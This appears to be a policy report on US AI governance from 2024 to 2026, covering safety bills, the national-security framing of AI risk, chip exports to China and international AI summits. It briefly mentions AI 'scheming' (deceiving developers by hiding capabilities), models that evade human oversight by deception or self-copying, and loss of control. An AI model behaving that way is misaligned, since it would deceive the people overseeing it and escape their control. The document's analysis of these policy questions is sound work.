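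There is less evidence about the others. Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI one day after Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. OpenAI disclosed on November 30 that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which probably involved some sacrifice. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities could exceed people's, but they did not say who would enforce them. Brockman also helped pay for the campaign against Bores. Wanting limits on AI is consistent with opposing state laws that impose them, but he has not yet said which law he would support.

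## How safety advocates restated catastrophic risk as a security problem

On December 19, 2024, five senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It would have let the government forbid the release of a dangerous AI model, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly released it anyway. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the group, which included another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. Biden had only required developers to report on their most powerful models, so the senators were proposing much stricter control under a name that might appeal to Biden's critics. Trump first used the word "dominance" in an executive order on AI five weeks later.

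The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a test of how much a model added to people's ability to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. The developer would run the test and submit the results before releasing the model. The office could then spend up to 90 days reviewing the model's safeguards, and could prohibit the release if they were too weak. A developer that disagreed could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

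This resembled a license, but a business normally can't start without one, while here a release could go ahead unless the office stopped it. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" and compared the review to the government's vetting of foreign investments in American companies. They made these points in a press release with a plainer title than the bill's, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Four of them had earlier released an outline, which Senator Reed's office also announced as a framework to "mitigate extreme AI risks".

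The word "dominance" appears only in the bill's name. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead praised the senators for addressing "existential risks". That praise overstated the bill's scope. The senators had barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five named threats, so the office could not have required a test of whether a model might escape human control. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

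### Two strategies from one premise

Some safety researchers were already using the language of national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. On June 4, 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024), he released "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thought China could still catch up by building more power plants and stealing American algorithms.

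He argued that safety depended on the size of the American lead. Developers might need to stop for six months at the most dangerous point to make sure they could control their systems. A country two years ahead could pause that long, he wrote, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly race on. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break it. In *Parting Thoughts*, he summarized his position in three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up".

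Amodei made a similar argument in 2026, with the same weakness. By then the American lead was roughly seven or eight months, so a six-month stop would have used up most of it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treated superintelligence as a matter of national security but drew a very different conclusion. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission that Congress created in 2018, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their argument, as summarized in the AI Safety Newsletter, goes like this:

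1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control of it.
2. If it keeps control, it could use the system to undermine its rivals' security.
3. If it loses control, the system could undermine every state's security.
4. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they will threaten to sabotage the project, or actually do it.
5. A state that expects sabotage has a reason not to try for dominance in the first place.

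Hendrycks and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage between rival states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power attacks another because both would be destroyed. Sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They therefore opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would invite sabotage. The U.S.-China commission had recommended a similar project four months earlier.

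The third step is the most useful for safety advocates because it gives China's military leaders a reason to care whether an American company can control its own AI. The fourth is harder to accept. A government can usually tell when someone has fired a nuclear missile at it, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, based on a guess about how close it was. It would also risk retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the standoff more stable.

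### A bill that named loss of control

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It used the same computing threshold as Romney's bill but covered many more dangers.

| | Romney bill, 2024 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, with a test from the Commerce Department | The Energy Department, with classified tests |
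| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Use as a weapon, loss of control, "scheming", threats to infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| What the developer provides | Test results, and other materials on request | On request, its code, training data and the model itself |
| Power to block a release | Yes, if safeguards are too weak | Only if the developer does not take part |
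| Fines | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |

The Energy Department oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has many scientists with security clearances. Hawley and Blumenthal defined scheming as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. They also asked the department for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization.

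Some of the bill's definitions are too broad to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that replies in French to someone who asked for English. But the bill shows that a classified testing program can include loss of control and even everyday harms such as lost jobs.

### What calling something a security threat permits

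Political scientists call this kind of restatement securitization. In a theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. The audience then accepts measures that ordinary politics would rule out. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* stresses that this acceptance shows that the claim was persuasive, not that the threat was real.

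*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from within the AI safety field, compares two cross-border harms. If a country builds a coal plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighboring country, nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the country fires a missile that kills five people there, bombing the launch site becomes a serious possibility.

Advocates hoped that Republicans would listen if AI risk was described as a security problem. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, from November 2024, reports that "technological supremacy and national security" had "consistently resonated" with conservatives. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* advised safety groups to change their framing to suit the new government. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS AF, lists American leadership in chip manufacturing first among its policy priorities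 and asks donors to help "reduce global-scale risk". These aims can be compatible, but the combination may not reassure conservatives who already suspect that safety is a cover for another agenda.

Secrecy has a practical advantage too. A good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon must include questions whose answers would help someone build one, so the testers cannot publish it. Security work can also get money and exemptions more easily. Romney's bill, for example, authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

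The same secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether a test is any good. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that military safety standards can influence how regulators judge civilian systems. If the military accepts a lower standard to beat China, that standard could therefore spread to systems the public depends on.

The largest possible loss from the security framing is cooperation with China. *Against Aschenbrenner* relies on Nathan Sears's research on how great powers responded to ten issues, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that they tended to fail when each country put its own survival ahead of humanity's. The pattern is worrying, but ten cases cannot establish that the framing caused the failures. Governments may also turn to national security because cooperation already looks hopeless.

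### Does it feed the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity". It mainly objects that a country that mobilizes to win a lead will not want to give up any of that lead for safety. The Manhattan Project, for instance, continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that, in domestic politics, treating AI leadership as a national security issue creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

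Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, replied in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the United States was in two races, one against China for economic and military supremacy and another toward superintelligence that set "humanity against time". He said the country had to win the first "without triggering disaster in the second". Hendrycks and his co-authors have a stronger answer because they argue that trying to win outright is itself the danger.

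The critics are right that opponents of regulation can easily use the same argument. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google cited national security when they asked for fewer rules. But advocates did not start the race, since officials in both parties had been describing AI as a contest for years before "Situational Awareness" appeared. An advocate who refused to discuss China would have left that subject to people who wanted no safeguards.

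### Risks without an enemy

Another objection is that security work favors dangers caused by people who intend harm. In February 2025, the week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared an exclusive focus on misuse to checking who is flying an airplane without checking whether the airplane is safe. A system that fails while running an electricity grid can do great damage even if nobody intends harm. The center, an advocacy group, did not object to renaming the American institute as long as its staff kept working on both misuse and the safety of the systems themselves.

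Hawley and Blumenthal showed that legislators can do this. So did Hendrycks and his co-authors, who treated loss of control as a threat to every state. But an official short of time will probably start with hackers, terrorists and hostile governments, which security agencies already know how to handle.

### Did the new language work?

Few Republicans in Congress backed the bills. Jerry Moran of Kansas was the only one to cosponsor Romney's. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists only one cosponsor for Hawley's bill, a Democrat. A later draft bill from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" with headings that match Hawley's, but combines it with rules to protect children online.

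Advocates had more success outside Congress. Brendan Steinhauser founded the Alliance for Secure AI to reach conservatives. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025), he still used the older word, naming Hawley, Bannon, Tucker Carlson and Florida governor Ron DeSantis as allies in the fight for "AI security and safety". *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, describes his talk there, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies asked Trump to test and approve the most powerful models before their release (Axios, 2026). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Steinhauser and Miller among the signatories, along with dozens of pastors and regional activists.

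Many of these conservatives took up the issue out of concern for their children rather than concern about China. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* traces much of the alliance to a 2025 proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed it because it would have undone a law she had just helped pass to protect children. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that a conservative coalition started in March 2026 with a budget of at least eight figures, and that it included the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation.

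Polls also suggest that Republican voters did not need the security argument. Gallup found that 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats. Raising the subject of China may even backfire, because America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Republicans preferred to limit rapid AI development but that the threat of China taking the lead could soften that support.

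None of these pollsters described the same policy to some voters as "safety" and to others as "security", which would be the best way to measure the effect of the wording. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from focus groups held in July and August 2026. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children, then moved to AI systems that had escaped their developers' limits, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, but this result counts against leading with weapons, and Romney's bill had excluded nearly all the topics that message began with.

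The best evidence that the new language influenced policy is Trump's June 2026 review program, which, like the advocates' proposals, justifies government testing before release on national security grounds. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the Treasury and two security agencies are in charge of the program's classified benchmark. Advocates may have made such a program easier for Republicans to accept. But Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model that can break into banks, two months earlier, and it would have worried officials however the risk was described. Klare quotes Steinhauser himself as saying in February 2026 that the politics had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing".

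Trump's program is also narrower than either Senate bill. Its benchmark covers only one of the five threats in Romney's bill. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to test for models that deceive their own developers, but the benchmark would miss such a model unless it was also very good at hacking.

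## Two meanings of dominance: selling American chips abroad or withholding them

Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" left open whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. China hawks measure dominance by how much more computing power American companies have than Chinese companies. Export advocates measure it by how much of the world runs on American chips and models. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, the American share of the market grows but the gap in computing power shrinks, so export advocates count the sale as progress and hawks count it as a loss.

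Both views came up at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026. The chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, said that the race was "not simply about market share" and that the country had to preserve its "sovereignty and dominance" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The witness, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put market share first. He wrote that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that Americans should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. Hawks want a much bigger margin. A country with 20 percent more computing power than its rival would meet Huang's condition but would hardly be dominant.

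The disagreement is narrower when the buyer is not Chinese. A German hospital that uses Nvidia chips adds to American market share and gives Chinese developers nothing. Hawks have little objection to such sales. They worry more about places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where a buyer might smuggle chips to China or rent them to Chinese companies over the internet.

### What each side has to assume

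Hawks assume that China will be unable to make enough good chips of its own for years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the export controls should stay. Hawks also doubt that anyone can control what happens to a chip once it is in China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that sales to civilian companies would also help military users who are barred from buying the chips.

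Export advocates assume that Huawei's chips will soon be good enough to replace Nvidia's. If so, a ban gives Huawei a large home market without competition, and the profits pay for better chips that it can sell around the world. They also assume that customers come to depend on American software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks made a similar case while he was Trump's AI adviser.

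These two assumptions are hard to hold together. If Huawei's chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's, Chinese companies can switch whenever their government tells them to, so they are not very dependent. If Huawei's chips are much worse, Nvidia has little to fear from Huawei and a ban would hold China back. The export argument works best if the quality of Huawei's chips is somewhere in between, so that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's but could manage without them. That is possible, because software for Huawei's chips will improve faster if Chinese developers have no alternative.

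Estimates of Huawei's capacity depend on whether they count dies, the pieces of silicon at the center of chips, or finished computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. But dies are useless for AI without fast memory, which SemiAnalysis identified as the bottleneck. Estimates of finished computing power are far lower. The Institute for Progress (2026), which favors controls, estimated that a million of Nvidia's H200 chips would be about four times China's own output for the year, which puts that output at the equivalent of some 250,000 H200s.

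The scale of chip smuggling into China suggests that the shortage is real. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Chinese companies would be unlikely to buy so many smuggled chips if Huawei could supply what they needed.

There is less evidence that Chinese buyers would become dependent on American technology, mainly because the Chinese government has tried to prevent it. In September 2025 it banned companies from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). ITIF, a think tank that generally supports exports, took the ban as a sign that American controls had been giving China the protected market it wanted for its own chipmakers. That inference is reasonable, but a government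 that can shut Nvidia out can also let in just enough chips to relieve a shortage. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Chinese supporters of buying American chips want to use them to speed up China's AI progress. The case for exports is therefore stronger for countries that have no chip industry to protect.

### From Biden's limits to the Gulf deals

The Biden administration issued the most ambitious version of the hawks' policy, the "diffusion rule," on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with larger allowances for governments and companies that accepted security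 conditions.

Nvidia objected, and so did governments in the middle group, which included India, Switzerland and the Gulf states. Sacks argued that the limits would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. Both announcements suit export advocates, because they made it easier for other countries to buy American chips and riskier for them to buy Chinese ones.

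Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Two days later, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Officials reportedly discussed letting the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical country over about three years. Deliveries still needed licenses, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for Humain and the Emirati company G42.

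On July 23, 2025, Trump turned the export advocates' argument into a program with Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A "stack" is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications. Under the order, groups of companies could propose complete packages for foreign customers, and the ones officials selected could get government loans and diplomatic help. The stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI made by America's adversaries. Hawks could support the order because companies still had to obey export controls and it did not commit the United States to selling anything to China.

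### The H20 and the H200

Trump changed his mind about sales to China several times. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden's limits. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and canceled orders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had already bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal in processing power to about 224,000 H100s. The H20 runs trained models better than that comparison suggests, because it has a lot of fast memory.

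In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve H20 sales after all. Lutnick defended the decision by saying that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined 19 other former officials and experts in asking Lutnick to reverse it. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The payment raised legal questions, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also did not address the hawks' objection, because giving the government a share of the revenue would not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military.

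On December 8, 2025, some weeks after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's best chip before its Blackwell generation. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's paper. The decision broke the assurance Lutnick had given about second-best chips less than five months earlier. The government's share rose to 25 percent and would now be collected as a tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them on to China. This route let the government collect its share as a tax on imports rather than a questionable charge on exports.

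CFR wrote that the decision effectively ended the policy Jake Sullivan announced in 2022 of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". But Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, including the B30A, a weakened version it had designed for the Chinese market. In effect, he returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

### What the H200s would add

The Commerce Department's rule of January 13, 2026 allowed officials to license H200 sales to China case by case, up to half the number sold in the United States. IAPS estimated American sales of the H200 and a similar AMD chip at a little under two million, which would let China buy about 890,000.

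If, as Epoch AI estimates, smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's computing power, the baseline total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about two million H100s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so each H200 counts as one H100.

| H200s reaching Chinese companies | Increase in China's computing power |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (10,000 for each of ten companies) | 5% |
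| 600,000 (the number reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November 2026) | 30% |
| 890,000 (the estimated limit under the January rule) | 45% |
| 2 million (a low estimate of demand without limits) | 100% |

The percentages are rough because Epoch AI thought the smuggled total could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Across that range, 890,000 H200s would add between about 30 and 55 percent. They would match almost four years of Chinese production at the Institute for Progress's rate. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a higher estimate, by the Center for a New American Security, that Huawei alone would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. At that rate, the 890,000 chips would match a little over two years of production.

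Hawks care most about how China's computing power compares with that of the United States. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues 2025), which the Institute for Progress published the day before Trump's announcement, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Selling China a million H200s would multiply its new supply by about five and cut the American advantage to between 4 and 10 times. With unlimited sales, the paper estimated, the advantage could fall as low as 1.2 times. The starting figure makes the controls look more effective than they were, because it assumes no smuggling, when there was a substantial amount, and leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

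The number of chips matters at least as much as the decision to sell any. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this point that December, contrasting a few hundred thousand H200s with several million. Developers use chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, and better products bring in money for more chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the US sells China chips no better than those China can already make in large numbers, and limits the quantity. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of each American advance. In 2025 the H200 was better than the chips China could make in large numbers, which suggests that Trump conceded more than competition with Huawei required.

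### The position in late 2026

Few H200s reached China. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government was letting in limited numbers. Each approved company had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne, American officials had approved ten buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, or just under 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

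The main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government, and the American government had not been slow to approve them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Export advocates had warned that American controls would shut Nvidia out of China, but by 2026 China's own controls were doing much to keep it out.

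On November 16 the administration moved back toward the hawks with a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, which the controls on shipping did not prevent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that sellers now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit works out to about 760 H200s. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for American companies operating there. The same rule formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, 18 months after the department stopped enforcing it.

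The rule may matter much more than the H200 decision. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate would have brought in less than $10 billion. Nvidia said it had enough other customers to make up the loss. But customers in Malaysia or Singapore who cannot get American chips may look at Huawei's, so the rule gives up some market share to protect the gap in computing power.

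Officials were openly divided over enforcement. A press release from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for a department to describe its own regulation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it."

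Huang also resigned as chief executive in November over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed. He was out for only a short time, and Trump publicly supported his return. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the law.

### Congress sides with the hawks

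Members of Congress had been trying to limit Trump's freedom to approve sales since 2025. The main bills were:

| Bill | What it would do | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | In the annual defense bill that the Senate passed 77–20 in October 2025; dropped from the final version |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | Cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–2 in January 2026; leaders have agreed to add it to the new defense bill |
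| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders have agreed to add it to the new defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on selling China chipmaking equipment | Leaders have agreed to add it to the new defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips rented over the internet | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026 |

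Most of the positions in the last column come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final defense bill, so none of these bills was law. The bills also leave the H200 decision in place, although Congress could use the 30-day review to block particular licenses.

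Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Nvidia had lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with the White House's support. At the December hearing, Banks said the company had spent $5 million fighting his bill and accused Huang of now pretending to support it. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants much stricter regulation of AI at home, supported all three measures headed for the defense bill, as did Scott, who rarely agrees with her on regulating business.

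Other Republicans outside the administration took the same side. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on China, backed a bill in June 2026 to protect the controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Pottinger testified against the H200 sales, and Steve Bannon attacked them on his broadcasts. Amodei had wanted tighter controls since at least January 2025. Huang and Sacks, the best-known supporters of selling, had some allies in conservative politics. One of them, the former Kansas congressman Todd Tiahrt, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should keep chip restrictions out of the defense bill because they would hurt the American industry.

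### How much the goal of dominance decided

Both sides could plausibly defend their position as the way to achieve dominance, because Trump's January 2025 order does not define the word. The order gives economic competitiveness and national security as reasons for wanting dominance, but the two can conflict when the question is whether to sell chips to China.

The goal did exclude some arguments. A company that simply wanted Chinese customers had to explain how selling to them would help the United States win. Someone who thought advanced AI was dangerous in anyone's hands, and that every country should therefore have fewer chips, could not make that case in terms of American dominance. Amodei came closest, but he presented the extra time that chip controls might allow for safety work as a benefit of keeping ahead of China.

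Trump's stated goal was always dominance, but his choice between selling chips and withholding them depended on other things. He allowed the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang and a summit with Xi, and his government collected a quarter of the value of the chips. His officials tightened the rules on remote access after the Megaspeed affair embarrassed them and while Congress was preparing to act. Between April 2025 and November 2026, he blocked the H20, released it, approved a much better chip and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

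## How other governments moved from safety towards competitiveness

In Paris in February 2025, Vance told other governments that joint work on AI safety was no longer an American priority. Many of them were already losing interest in it. In November 2023, 28 countries had jointly warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By February 2026, three times as many had signed a declaration on AI that did not mention that danger. Washington encouraged this change and affected its timing, but most of the causes predated Trump's second term.

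### The four summits

| Summit | Who signed | On catastrophic risk | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade human oversight | China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing | United States, Britain |
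| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nothing | None of the leading AI powers |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) said that harm from AI could be "either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both people who misuse AI and systems that do not do what their makers intended. It expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also mentioned bias and privacy, and it asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The countries that signed it promised to study the risks together and to meet again at "future international AI Safety Summits", but they did not agree to limit anything.

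Governments went into the most detail about catastrophic risk at the Seoul summit. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes all three texts from the summit, ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. But the leaders' declaration, signed the day before the ministers' statement, already made safety one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity.

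The Paris statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy, and does not mention the thresholds. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", where the signatories praised the first two summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" (roughly, misinformation).

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

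The American government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections concern ideology and international institutions. The government could not have objected to language about catastrophic risk, because the statement contained none.

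Britain objected to the statement for almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government minister repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied that it was following Trump, saying, "This isn't about the US".

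The statement was vague about security, but a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which is at least as vague, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation for its refusal. Both times, Britain made the same choice as the United States. It also had a reason to avoid a quarrel in February 2025, because Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminum and the British government was trying not to retaliate. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Two decisions are not much evidence, but a wish to stay close to Washington fits both better than the official reason.

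### What everyone could sign in New Delhi

The British had limited the first summit to about 100 people, while India let in 300,000. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described the event as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The declaration, in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), does not use the word "safety". Its paragraph on security recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all signed it.

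Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration still signed the declaration because it was open to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since the declaration required nothing of governments or companies.

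The administration also promoted American AI exports. India and many other countries wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Kratsios adapted the export advocates' version of dominance to this aim. He told these countries that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", which American companies would supply. The White House's account, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presented the rejection of global governance as part of the pursuit of sovereignty.

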